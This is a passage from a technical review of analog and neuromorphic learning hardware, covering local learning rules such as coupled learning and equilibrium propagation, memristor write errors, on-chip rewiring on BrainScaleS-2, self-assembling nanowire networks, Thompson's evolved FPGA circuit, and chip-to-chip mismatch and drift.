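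*Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright and colleagues, 2022) extended the same division of labour to physical systems in general. In its method, physics-aware training, the physical system produces the output and a digital model of it supplies the slopes. The model has to be accurate, because the system learns from the model's slopes and not its own. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods built on digital models have a "simulation-reality gap", which widens as a system grows and more imperfect components contribute to it.

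### Learning from a feedback controller

Two groups in Zurich have tried to deliver the error to each neuron as an electric current, so that the synapses can use it on the spot. Saponati and colleagues pair each output neuron with two controller neurons. Both compare the neuron's spikes with a stream of target spikes. One controller fires when the output neuron is too quiet and excites it, and the other fires when it is too active and inhibits it. The feedback current *I*_fb therefore carries both the size and the sign of the error, and each weight follows the rule

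Δ*w* = *η* *I*_fb *s*

where *s* is 1 when a spike arrives on that connection and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target is 20 spikes per second and the neuron fires at 12. While the exciting controller pushes the rate up, every connection that delivers spikes grows stronger, and silent connections stay the same. As the weights improve, the controller supplies less current and the weights change by smaller amounts. The controllers can be switched off after training. Unlike STDP, the rule strengthens a connection only while the output is below a target that someone has set.

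The first paper tested this entirely in simulation. The second, *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (Haag, Metzner and colleagues, 2026), moved the network to DYNAP-SE, a mixed-signal chip with 1,024 analog neurons. Because the chip's analog synapses are noisy, the group represented a stronger weight by adding more parallel connections between the same two units. They also used ten physical neurons for each unit and averaged their firing rates.

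The harder test was the Yin-Yang problem, in which the network receives the position of a point in the yin-yang symbol and must decide whether it lies in the yin, the yang or one of the dots. With four inputs and three output units, the chip classified 67% of the test points correctly. Simulations of the same rule averaged 63%, and a conventional single-layer network trained with backpropagation reached 66%. The simulated score varied by about three points between runs, so the chip's small lead is probably not meaningful. The chip scored 100% on an easier task, telling which of two inputs was firing faster.

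No single-layer network can do well on the Yin-Yang problem, because the regions have curved boundaries. The result therefore suggests that the rule gets about as much as possible out of one layer, even on imperfect circuits. It doesn't show that the rule can assign credit, since a single layer has no hidden neurons whose errors must be calculated. Haag and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper network would need another rule to learn the feedback connections to its hidden layers.

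The experiment also relied heavily on an outside computer, which supplied the inputs and targets, estimated the feedback current from the controllers' spikes, calculated each weight change and rewired the synapses accordingly. The chip ran the output neurons and the controllers in real time. Haag's group hopes to build the learning rule into a future chip.

The simulations give some reason to think the rule would work in analog circuits. Accuracy held steady while mismatch between components stayed below 10%. Mismatch in analog circuits is typically around 20%, and at that level replacing each neuron with a pair restored the original performance.

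### Comparing two settled states

The transistor network in Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, comes much closer to learning by itself. It relies on a property of electrical networks. When someone fixes the voltages at a few points of a network of resistors, the remaining voltages settle where the network as a whole dissipates the least power. With conductance *K*ⱼ and voltage drop *V*ⱼ on each link, that power is

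*P* = *K*₁*V*₁² + *K*₂*V*₂² + … + *K*ₙ*V*ₙ²

In coupled learning, the circuit settles twice for each training example. In the free state, only the inputs are fixed, and the circuit produces its own output. In the clamped state, the inputs are the same, but the output is held slightly closer to the right answer. Forcing the circuit away from its natural state takes power, so the clamped power *P*_C is higher than the free power *P*_F unless the output is already correct. The goal of training is to reduce this difference to zero.

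At first sight each link would need to know about the whole network to do that. But the settled voltages already minimise the power, so a small change in one conductance *K* has no indirect effect through the other links, to a first approximation. It changes the total only by that link's own *V*². Each link can therefore reduce the difference by following

Δ*K* = *γ* (*V*_F² − *V*_C²)

where *V*_F and *V*_C are its own voltage drops in the free and clamped states, and *γ* sets the speed of learning.

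The smallest useful example has two links in series. Link A connects an input at 0.4 volts to the output, and link B connects the output to ground at 0 volts. Both conductances start at 1, so the output settles halfway between the input and ground, at 0.2 volts. The target is 0.3 volts, and clamping moves the output half of the way there, to 0.25 volts.

| | Free drop | Clamped drop | *V*_F² − *V*_C² | New conductance with *γ* = 10 |
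|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | 0.20 V | 0.15 V | +0.0175 | 1.175 |
| Link B | 0.20 V | 0.25 V | −0.0225 | 0.775 |

With the new conductances, the output settles at 0.24 volts. The error reached both links through the circuit's own voltages, and neither link received a separate error signal or any information about the other.

Dillavou and colleagues built a network of 32 such links from transistors. Each transistor's conductance depends on a gate voltage held on a capacitor. They made two copies of the network, one for each state, and had each pair of matching transistors share a capacitor. A small analog circuit at each pair compared the two voltage drops and charged or discharged the capacitor accordingly.

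The transistor network learned the XOR function in about five seconds of training time. XOR's output should switch on only if exactly one of two inputs is on. No network of ordinary resistors can compute this, however large, because its output is always a weighted sum of its inputs. A transistor's conductance also changes with the voltages on either side of it, which makes the network nonlinear. The network also learned to fit various bent lines. Once trained, it produced each answer in about a microsecond.

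A computer still chose the examples, applied the input and target voltages, took the measurements and switched learning on and off. It did not calculate any weight changes or simulate the circuit, so the title is fair about the learning itself. The designers consider it an advantage that the components don't need to be addressed individually. This could be a drawback for an overseer, because a larger chip of this design might have no built-in means of reading its weights.

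The prototype has other weaknesses. Its learning circuits draw about 100 milliwatts per link, and its capacitors don't hold their voltages well. Small biases in the circuits that compare the two states also limit accuracy, because the states become nearly identical as the output approaches its target, and the remaining difference becomes smaller than the components' errors.

In their 2025 paper, Dillavou and colleagues reduced this last problem by always clamping the output a fixed distance away and letting the links learn for a shorter time when the error was small. This makes learning slightly less local, because the same signal has to set the learning time for every link, but the 32-link network fit its training data much more precisely. The network also then showed double descent, which did not appear with the earlier method. In this pattern, known from large digital networks, errors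 on new data first rise and then fall as the number of adjustable weights grows relative to the training data.

### From 32 links to thousands

According to Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, nobody had built a nonlinear network of this kind with more than 32 links by November 2026. They tested larger networks only in a detailed circuit simulator on an ordinary computer. A simulated network of 1,247 transistors recognised small images of handwritten digits with 98.06% accuracy, compared with about 96% for standard linear classifiers. With realistic noise and mismatch, it scored 96.9%. Their largest simulated network had 13,664 transistors and generated grammatical sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols.

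These results are encouraging about noise and size, but they are less informative about credit assignment. Neither network has any inner points, because every transistor connects an input directly to an output. A third network, which classified radar signals with 97.2% accuracy, had five inner points, but nearly all of its learning took place on links attached to the output. Training moved the gate voltages on the links that ran straight from input to output by an average of 546 millivolts, compared with 4.7 millivolts on the links into the inner points.

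Better evidence on depth comes from a close relative of coupled learning. Equilibrium propagation also compares two settled states, but it adds a gentle pull towards lower error instead of fixing the output. If *F* is the system's energy including that pull, and *β* is the pull's strength, then the slope of the error *C* with respect to any weight *θ* is approximately

∂*C*/∂*θ* ≈ (1/*β*) [∂*F*/∂*θ* (pulled) − ∂*F*/∂*θ* (free)]

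As *β* shrinks towards zero, this becomes exactly the slope that backpropagation calculates. Clamping offers no such guarantee in general.

In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. So the principle can assign credit through ten layers with little loss of accuracy. But the whole experiment ran on graphics processors, and it isn't clear that any efficient circuit could settle the way this network requires. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to scaling up physical versions is what those systems can compute, more than the learning rule.

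### How far local rules trail backpropagation

The gap depends a good deal on how strictly "local" is defined. Networks trained with STDP, a strictly local rule, work well only up to about five layers, according to Caviglia and colleagues. The best early deep STDP network scored 98.4% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, STDP-trained networks remain much less accurate than those trained with backpropagation and surrogate gradients.

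Other rules do better by giving up some locality. Some keep a fading trace at each synapse, which removes the need to store the past, but still send error signals back through the layers. Others give every layer its own small classifier and its own error, so no error signal has to travel between layers. But an early layer may then learn something that helps its own classifier and is of little use to later layers. Caviglia's group also ran many of the rules on the same tasks, using about 850 hours of graphics-processor time, but they don't present the results as a definitive ranking.

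Dupuis and colleagues provide a direct comparison for conventional networks, which use numbers instead of spikes. Their own rule, channel-wise spatial gradient learning, assigns some of each layer's outputs to each category of image. It trains one layer at a time to respond with more varied detail in the outputs that belong to the right category. An earlier rule of the same family rewarded strong responses of any kind, which a layer could achieve by lighting up uniformly. The comparison also includes direct feedback alignment, which sends the final error to every layer through fixed random connections. All of them trained the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10:

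| Learning rule | Accuracy with exact updates | Accuracy with fixed-size updates |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Spatial gradient rule | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| Earlier rule, rewarding strong responses | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 38.7% | 44.8% |

With exact updates, the best local rule trailed backpropagation by less than three points. The last column shows results when each update keeps only its direction and all updates are the same size. Backpropagation did much worse under this restriction, which matters because real memory devices offer updates of roughly fixed size.

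### Writing to imperfect synapses

A voltage pulse changes a memristor's conductance by an amount that nobody can fully control, whereas digital memory stores exactly the number that a learning rule sends it. Dupuis and colleagues applied thousands of identical weak pulses to each of 1,189 phase-change devices and 1,268 filamentary memristors, in which a pulse partly dissolves a thin conducting thread. On average, a pulse raised the conductance of a phase-change device by 14.9 nanosiemens and lowered that of a filamentary memristor by 3.2 nanosiemens. Individual steps varied widely, and very large ones were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

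Engineers can correct such errors by reading the device after each pulse and trying again, as HERMES does when it loads its weights. This is practical when the weights are loaded once, but a chip that learns has to update them constantly, and the extra pulses consume energy and wear out the devices. The alternative is to send one weak pulse without checking the result. Since these pulses push a device in only one direction, each weight is stored as the difference between two devices. A pulse to one device raises the weight, and a pulse to the other lowers it.

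Write errors especially harm backpropagation, because its error signals pass back through the faulty weights. A bad write in a late layer distorts the corrections for all the layers before it, which leads to more bad writes. When each layer learns from its own error, a bad write doesn't distort the error signals of other layers in this way, although faulty early layers still pass poorer signals forwards.

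To measure the effect, the group simulated networks whose weights followed the recorded behaviour of the real devices. On the house-number task the results were:

| Simulated device | Spatial gradient rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 82.5%, with 6.4 pulses per device | 82.2%, with 378 pulses per device |
| Filamentary memristor | 84.9%, with 1,688 pulses per device | 31.5%, with 3,279 pulses per device |

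With exact updates the two methods had reached 93.6% and 95.1%, so both paid a price for the imperfect devices.

The difference was also large when the network learned from one example at a time, as a chip in continuous use might have to. With simulated memristors, the local rule scored 93.2% on handwritten digits and backpropagation scored 56.5%. On the harder house-number task with the same devices, both did little better than guessing.

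The local rule's advantage depends on the noise. When Dupuis and colleagues made pulses more likely for larger corrections, backpropagation recovered almost fully and led by up to 6.9 points as long as the write errors were small. The local rule led only when they were large. The rule also relies on the spatial structure of images and showed no consistent benefit in networks without that structure. The device data were real, but a computer simulated all the learning. Even on a finished chip, digital circuits beside the array would have to calculate the changes and select the pulses.

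In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained physical arrays of up to 8,064 memristors to tell four species of bear apart. One of their learning rules runs the network twice, with a correct and an incorrect label, and trains each layer to respond more strongly to the correct one. Another needs only one run. Over five trials each, the two rules averaged 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, and backpropagation averaged 90.0%, a difference well within the variation between trials. The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month.

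Software also did a large share of this work. A network trained beforehand on ImageNet turned each photograph into 32 numbers, and the memristors only classified those numbers. The pulses and conductance readings were physical, but a computer multiplied the inputs by the measured conductances and calculated the updates. In a smaller test with a single layer, the array did the multiplication, and accuracy averaged 69.5%.

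Backpropagation performed no worse here, although it failed in the later simulations with the same type of memristor. The most likely reason is depth. The bear classifier had two layers, so the errors passed back through only one set of faulty weights, and a computer did the arithmetic exactly. The simulated network had six layers to train. The case for local rules on analog memory therefore rests mainly on deeper networks, which nobody has yet trained on a physical array with these single, uncorrected pulses.

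## How the hardware forms its own wiring

The learning rules in the last section mostly change the strengths of existing connections. The layout of those connections also matters, because a neuron can learn only from the inputs that reach it. There are at least three ways for hardware to get a layout that no designer has drawn: a chip can rewire itself under a rule, a material can assemble itself, or an evolutionary search can try out circuits on a physical chip and keep the ones that work. People still decide a great deal in advance with each method, but what they decide differs.

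### Why a chip would need to rewire

Adult brains keep removing synapses and growing new ones. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of this structural plasticity, reports that strong synapses tend to last longer than weak ones. Nobody can yet predict exactly where or when a synapse will appear or vanish, so researchers treat these events as random, with probabilities that depend on the synapse's strength, the neuron's recent activity and many other factors.

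Fauth and colleagues argue that, over time, rewiring a network is not equivalent to adjusting its weights. They accept the equivalence only as a first approximation for a network at a single moment, because a missing connection has the same effect as one with a weight of zero. Synapses also take up space and use energy, and most neuromorphic chips have a hard limit on how many they can hold. IBM's TrueNorth and the full-size BrainScaleS-2 have only 256 synapses per neuron, so a neuron with thousands of potentially useful inputs can have only a fraction of them at once.

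Chips get around this limit without growing new wires. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) describes virtual connections, like those on BrainScaleS-2, which a chip rewires by changing addresses in a memory.

### The BrainScaleS-2 rewiring experiment

Billaudelle, Cramer and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration on analog neurons in *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system*. They used a small prototype of BrainScaleS-2 with 32 neurons and 32 synapses per neuron. Its task was to sort irises into three species, using a well-known set of measurements of 150 flowers. The team used only petal length and width, so each flower could be represented as a point on a plane.

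They scattered 48 artificial receptors at random over this map. The closer a flower's point lies to a receptor, the more spikes the receptor sends. Three label neurons, one per species, had to learn which receptors to use. There were 144 possible connections, but each label neuron had only six synapses in use, so 18 connections existed at any time.

The team divided the receptors into six bundles of eight and sent each bundle into one synapse row. The address stored in each synapse picked out one of the eight receptors in its row. Each label neuron therefore had 8⁶ = 262,144 possible wirings.

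The embedded processor on the chip updated every weight *w* after each pass through the training flowers, or epoch:

Δ*w* = *α* *f* − *β* *ν* *w* + *γ* *η*

The first term is a one-sided version of STDP. Analog sensors measure *f*, which is how often the receptor fired just before the label neuron. The reverse order has no effect. The second term weakens the connection in proportion to its weight and to the label neuron's firing rate *ν*. This limits growth and makes a neuron's synapses compete, because a strong connection that raises the firing rate makes all the others decay faster. In the third term, *η* is a random number that lets weights drift and helps them escape poor settings. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the size of each effect.

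The random term averages out to zero, so a weight settles where the first two terms balance:

*w* ≈ *α**f* / (*β**ν*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *βν* is 0.2 for one label neuron. A receptor that often fires just before the neuron might have *αf* = 6, so its weight would settle near 30, while a receptor that rarely does might have *αf* = 1 and a weight that settles near 5. A threshold of 15 would separate the two.

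Every five epochs, the processor checked for synapses with weights below a threshold. It gave each of these synapses the address of a randomly chosen receptor from the same bundle and a low starting weight. The new weight had five epochs to rise above the threshold. The rewiring step took about 69 nanoseconds per synapse, compared with 240 for the STDP term.

At first the chip replaced connections often. Later, on average, five of each label neuron's six synapses were connected to useful receptors, and the sixth kept switching. Over 20 random starts, accuracy on flowers held back from training rose from chance level to as much as 92.3%. Without rewiring, each label neuron's six synapses gave it access to only six receptors, and the network did much worse.

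For comparison, the team wired the network by hand, using the whole data set to pick the most active receptor in each bundle for each species. This worked about as well as the wiring the chip had found from local signals. Giving all the hand-picked connections the same weight lowered accuracy only slightly. On this task, then, accuracy depended mostly on which connections were made, and the weights mattered mainly because they determined which connections the chip kept.

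After 200 epochs, the team moved all the receptors to new random places on the map. The flowers and species stayed the same, but the connections the chip had learned now came from the wrong places, and accuracy fell to roughly chance. Within a few epochs the old weights decayed below the threshold, the chip began replacing connections quickly again, and accuracy recovered. At 137 milliseconds per epoch, the 200 epochs before the change took less than half a minute.

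That recovery depended on an external teaching signal, a separate source of spikes that excited the correct label neuron whenever a flower of its species appeared during training. After the receptors moved, this signal kept the label neurons firing, so *ν* stayed high while *f* fell, and the second term could erase the old weights. If the label neurons had stopped firing, *f* and *ν* would both have dropped to zero, leaving only the random drift. A chip in the field without a teaching signal might therefore keep useless connections, or strengthen whichever ones happened to make its neurons fire.

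The task was also tiny, with two measurements per flower and 30 test flowers per run. Software outside the network compared the three firing rates to pick the winner, and an ordinary computer generated the receptors' spikes. But the chip itself calculated every change to the weights and wiring.

People fixed the number of neurons and synapses, the bundles, the update rule with its constants, and the teaching signal. The process selected 18 of the 144 connections to keep, and the stored addresses record exactly which ones. The same wiring also worked on other neurons of the same chip with little loss of accuracy.

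### Rewiring since 2020

Progress on analog neurons has been slow. The neuromorphic examples that Fauth and colleagues listed in October 2026 all date from 2021 or earlier, and this experiment is still the one they cite for BrainScaleS-2. Their other examples include an analog system that relied on an external FPGA to do the rewiring, and two generations of the digital SpiNNaker machine.

The full-size BrainScaleS-2 chip can rewire itself in the same way. Spilger and colleagues have since given users a common language for describing networks and learning rules, but their demonstration changed only the connection weights.

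Other recent chips that learn by themselves keep the wiring fixed. In one design from *Syn2Logic* (2026), each neuron has 18 synapses, and a fixed mask enables three of them. The chip learns the strengths of those three with STDP but can never activate the other 15, even if their inputs would be useful.

Rewiring has gone further in software and on reconfigurable digital chips. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) describes a model of the cortex that keeps each neuron's number of inputs roughly constant and swaps active connections for silent ones at set intervals, guided by correlations in activity. *Embedded FPGA Acceleration of Brain-Like Neural Networks* (2025) runs models of this kind on small FPGAs. According to Fauth and colleagues, networks that start with few connections and rewire during training can match the accuracy of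 fully connected ones and train much faster. The principle seems sound, so the lack of newer analog examples probably has more to do with how few groups have suitable chips than with rewiring itself.

Arrays of analog memory devices can instead learn by removing connections from a random network. This suits memristors, which are difficult to set to an exact weight but easy to switch almost completely off. *Topology Optimization of Random Memristors for Input-Aware Dynamic SNN* (2024) describes a method that first programs the memristors without trying to control their values. The resulting randomness would harm ordinary weight storage, but here it provides the network's starting weights. Training then selects which connections to remove, and a reset pulse switches off the corresponding pair of devices. However, the method can only select among connections that the array already has.

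### How nanowire networks assemble themselves

To make a typical nanowire network, researchers prepare tiny wires in a liquid and put a drop of it on a surface with electrodes. Usually thousands of wires settle at random, forming even more junctions where they cross.

*Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens at a junction between silver wires. A thin insulating coating separates their metal cores. A voltage across the junction drives silver ions through the coating. On the other side, the ions turn back into metal and build up a filament that can be only a few atoms thick. As the filament grows, the junction conducts better. When the voltage stops, the filament tends to dissolve, so the memory in most junctions lasts only milliseconds to seconds.

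Rajesh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks*, use a simple model of this process. For a positive voltage *v* and a filament of size *x*:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* − *V*_set if *v* is above *V*_set

d*x*/d*t* = 0 if *v* lies between *V*_reset and *V*_set

d*x*/d*t* = −*b* (*V*_reset − *v*) if *v* is below *V*_reset

The filament grows when the voltage is above the upper threshold *V*_set, keeps its size between the two thresholds, and shrinks below the lower one. The parameter *b* sets how fast it shrinks.

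This rule acts on each junction separately, but the voltage across each junction depends on the others in the circuit. Suppose *V*_set is 0.15 volts and *V*_reset is 0.05 volts (illustrative values), and an experimenter applies 1 volt between two electrodes. One path between them crosses five identical junctions and another crosses ten. Each junction on the short path receives 0.2 volts, which is above *V*_set, so it grows stronger, while those on the long path receive 0.1 volts, which is between the two thresholds, and don't change.

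If one junction on the short path then becomes much more conductive than the others, almost none of the voltage drops across it. The other four now receive about 0.25 volts each and strengthen faster, so the whole path tends to become conductive. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) describes the end state as winner-takes-all, with most of the current flowing through a few routes. Junctions elsewhere can change too, even if nobody has applied a voltage to their part of the network, because every change redistributes the voltages.

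Nanowire networks can change their physical layout as well as the strengths of their connections. A large current can heat a wire until it breaks, and a new filament may later form across the gap. Caravelli and colleagues call this process "rewiring" and the ordinary strengthening of connections "reweighting". The break permanently alters the layout, whereas BrainScaleS-2 could restore an old connection by writing back its address.

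The researchers choose the materials, the density of wires and the positions of the electrodes. The wires themselves are placed at random, and the history of electrical signals then shapes the routes through them, all without reference to a task.

### Computing with an untrained network

Reservoir computing uses such a network without training it. The network, or reservoir, receives a signal and turns it into many voltages at different places. A separate output layer takes a weighted sum of the measured voltages, and training adjusts only the weights. Silver junctions give the reservoir the two properties this method requires. Its response is nonlinear, so the voltages contain combinations of inputs that a simple sum could not produce. It also has a fading memory, which means that recent inputs still affect the voltages and older ones no longer do.

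Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023), in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, tested this on a physical network of silver selenide wires over 16 electrodes. They converted each image of a handwritten digit into 784 voltage pulses, one per pixel, with brighter pixels giving higher voltages. Each pulse lasted a millisecond, so an image took about 0.8 seconds. The pulses entered at one electrode, another was grounded, and five more recorded the network's response.

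This produced 3,920 numbers per image, which a conventional computer used to train the output layer, correcting the weights after each of 50,000 images. The system then classified 93.4% of 10,000 new images correctly, or 91.6% with a single recording electrode.

The network accounts for only a small part of these scores. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels gets about 92% on the same images. With one electrode, the output layer had exactly as many inputs as there are pixels and did about as well. The extra electrodes gave the output layer more varied inputs, but the gain was modest.

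A second test by Zhu and colleagues shows more clearly that the network retains information about earlier inputs. They repeatedly fed in handwritten versions of the sequence 1-4-7-5-1-4-7-9 and tried to reconstruct an earlier digit from the network's conductance during the digits that followed. When they replaced some of the conductance data with voltages that carried no memory, the reconstructions got worse.

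But the fixed order of the digits also gave clues. Both 5 and 9 come just before 1-4-7, and the reconstruction of 9 improved sharply once the data also covered the next digit, which differs between the two. The experimenters recognise that some of the apparent recall was therefore inference from context.

### Nanowire research in 2025 and 2026

The newest work is largely theoretical. Rajesh and colleagues simulated a network of 500 wires and 9,905 junctions and used it to continue a chaotic signal, in which small errors grow quickly. After training, the system received its own predictions as input instead of the real signal. Over 100 steps, it scored 90.4% on a standard version of the task and 89.7% on a harder one.

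These percentages make the performance look better than it is. The score is 100% minus the typical error as a share of the signal's full range, so always guessing the midpoint of a plain sine wave would score about 65%.

The best results also used 20 samples from each recorded wire at every step. With a single sample, the scores dropped to 81.5% and 76.2%. In the runs the paper details, the output layer drew on more than 450 wires, while Zhu's device had only 16 electrodes. Having so few electrodes may not be much of an obstacle, since Caravelli and colleagues cite simulations in which a few electrodes did nearly as well as access to every point. Nobody has yet repeated the prediction on a physical network of this kind without extra samples or regular corrections from the real signal.

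*Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems* (Milano, Michieletti and colleagues, 2025) models a nanowire network as a partly random process, in which the input pulls the conductance towards a certain level while fluctuations disturb it. *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026), a numerical study of related networks, suggests that disorder is useful, because different control voltages often produced the same transformation in a highly symmetric network, which limits what it can compute.

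Training the inside of the network is harder. In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (2023), Rager and Webster wrote that they knew of no algorithm that trained a network purely by reweighting and rewiring, and that they considered controlling plasticity the main obstacle to applications. Caravelli and colleagues describe some progress since then. Experimenters compare the network's output with a target and apply corrective voltages, which strengthen some routes and weaken others. Networks trained this way have formed simple associations, and feedback has made short-lived memories last longer. It is not yet known how many associations such a network can hold.

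### Thompson's evolved circuit

Designers who use evolutionary search let the process determine even how a circuit works. The classic case is an experiment by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a tone at 1,000 cycles per second from one at 10,000. Its output was to stay at one voltage for the first tone and at another for the second.

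The search could use only a ten-by-ten corner of the cells on an FPGA. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. The circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip. This made the task hard, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds.

The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The more the output differed between the tones, the higher the score. The computer then made a new set of 50 by combining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random.

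After about 5,000 rounds, the best circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. Those rounds amount to some 250,000 five-second tests, or about two weeks of continuous testing.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones the circuit needed to work. Most of the hundred cells were unnecessary, but a few affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A normal circuit diagram would leave out both effects, and digital designers work hard to suppress them.

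The circuit was also closely tuned to the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, roughly the range the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its score. Another 100 rounds of evolution there restored perfect performance.

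These results arose because the score depended only on the output voltage of a real chip. Any physical effect that improved the score could survive, whether or not it was part of the chip's intended logic. A digital simulator leaves out the effects this circuit relied on, so a search in one could not have found it.

Thompson set the region of the chip, the tones, the scoring and the search method. The search determined all 1,800 configuration bits and, in effect, whether the chip would behave as a digital device. After the search ended, the configuration stayed the same, so the circuit did not learn as it ran.

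Evolutionary search can also be combined with self-assembly. In *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015), Bose, Lawrence and colleagues used an evolutionary search to choose the control voltages around a disordered cluster of gold particles. With suitable voltages, the same cluster could act as different logic gates without any of its particles moving.

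### How close this comes to brain development

A brain builds most of its structure before it has much experience to learn from. Cells divide and move into place, and genes and chemical signals guide their branches towards targets. Neural activity then helps determine which of the many early connections survive. Members of a species end up with broadly similar brains even though the genome doesn't specify each connection.

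The BrainScaleS-2 experiment resembles the last part of this process, and is even more like the turnover of synapses in adults. Weak connections disappear, random new ones take their place, and each neuron keeps about the same number of inputs. But the chip updated its wiring after the equivalent of two minutes of biological time, while structural change in the brain usually takes hours or days.

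The chip's rule is also far simpler than the biological process it imitates. Fauth and colleagues note that in the brain, a short burst of activity can create synapses while long-lasting high activity removes them, and that a neuron's shape and local supplies also play a part. A biological neuron can connect only to cells whose branches come close to its own, whereas on the chip all eight receptors in a bundle are equally easy to reach. The chip also cannot add neurons or determine how many synapses each one needs.

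Some designs copy the pruning of connections but not the growth that comes before it. Khacef, Girau and colleagues (2018), in *Neuromorphic hardware as a self-organizing computing system*, proposed a digital network that starts with links between neighbouring neurons, then drops those between neurons whose activity is poorly correlated. This is a reasonable imitation of pruning, and their early results showed that it could improve how well the network represented its inputs.

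Nanowire networks form physically, so they resemble developing tissue more than any programmed chip does, but the resemblance is mostly superficial. The wires settle where the liquid leaves them and don't grow towards anything. A second drop of the same liquid will produce a different network, because nothing like a genome guides how the wires are arranged. The later changes in the junctions correspond to plasticity in a brain that has already developed.

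Thompson's search resembles the evolution of a species. Each string of bits described a complete circuit, so the circuit did not have to grow from its instructions. Imitating an organism's development would require growing a much larger circuit from a short set of instructions and adjusting it to its surroundings as it grew. None of these experiments attempted that. The rewiring rule comes closest, but it only refines a network whose size and general plan people had already chosen.

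## Chip-to-chip differences and the copying of what was learned

Once a chip has learned something useful, its owner will probably want a second chip that can do the same. With purely digital hardware, the owner only has to copy a file. Copying is harder with analog circuits, because the same stored numbers can produce different behaviour on another chip, or on the same chip a month later.

### Mismatch, noise and drift

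Mismatch is a fixed difference between circuits, drift is a gradual change in a circuit, and noise makes a circuit respond differently each time it receives the same input. Engineers can measure mismatch once and correct for it, but they have to keep checking for drift, and they can't correct noise in advance.

The neuron in the earlier example, with a time constant of 10 microseconds, a drive of 20 millivolts and a threshold of 15, fired after 13.9 microseconds. Suppose its neighbour's threshold is 10% too high, at 16.5 millivolts. The neighbour fires after

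*t* = 10 · ln(20/3.5) ≈ 17.4 microseconds,

which is about 26% later. The delay is so long because the voltage climbs more and more slowly as it approaches its final level. With a weaker drive of 16 millivolts, the first neuron still fires, but the neighbour never does.

An error in the time constant has a milder effect, since a time constant 10% too long delays the spike by exactly 10%. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, measured how much 128 BrainScaleS-2 neurons differed at the ends of their adjustable ranges:

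| Property | Average and spread | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest membrane time constant | 0.6 ± 0.2 µs | 33% |
| Longest membrane time constant | 915 ± 140 µs | 15% |
| Longest synaptic time constant | 538 ± 98 µs | 18% |
| Largest synaptic current | 1.15 ± 0.03 µA | 3% |

Device-to-device variation differs even more among types of analog memory. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (2025) cites variation of 23.1% for one tantalum-oxide memristor and 1.1% for an electrochemical device. A modelled network using the magnetic memory it examines averaged 88% accuracy with device-to-device variation included, and 95.1% with only the write noise of a single device.

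*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) attributes noise to heat, interference between neighbouring circuits and slight instability in the stored analog settings. The experimenters sent the same train of twenty spikes through one synapse of a BrainScaleS-2 prototype twice, without changing any settings, and recorded two different voltage curves. When Kaiser and colleagues repeated one experiment five times on a single neuron, the spikes lined up well at first and then moved apart. Each spike resets the neuron and starts a new wait, so timing errors accumulate. If every interval varied independently by 2%, the 25th spike would typically be off by about 10% of an interval.

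Noise can also be useful. In the 2018 experiment, the prototype learned by reward to move the paddle in a version of the game Pong. Each of 32 neurons stood for a paddle position, and the neuron that fired most often determined where the paddle went. Noise sometimes caused a different neuron to fire most often, so the chip tried new moves and the reward could strengthen the good ones. A software simulation with perfectly repeatable neurons never did better than chance until the experimenters added noise.

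Drift matters most for analog memory. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), Wu, Wang and colleagues set 4,096 devices on a memristor chip to 16 conductance levels. Some of the lower levels rose slightly within two hours, but all 16 remained tightly grouped after a day. The memristor networks that Renaudineau and colleagues trained kept their accuracy for a month. Both tests were too short to show much about years of use.

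Rewriting the devices can reverse drift but uses some energy. Retraining can compensate for devices that have failed. In *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), a network's error was about 0.34 when 10% of its devices were stuck at their lowest conductance, and retraining reduced it to 0.086. Weights stored digitally, as they are on BrainScaleS-2, don't drift, but the analog circuits that apply them can.

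### How calibration works

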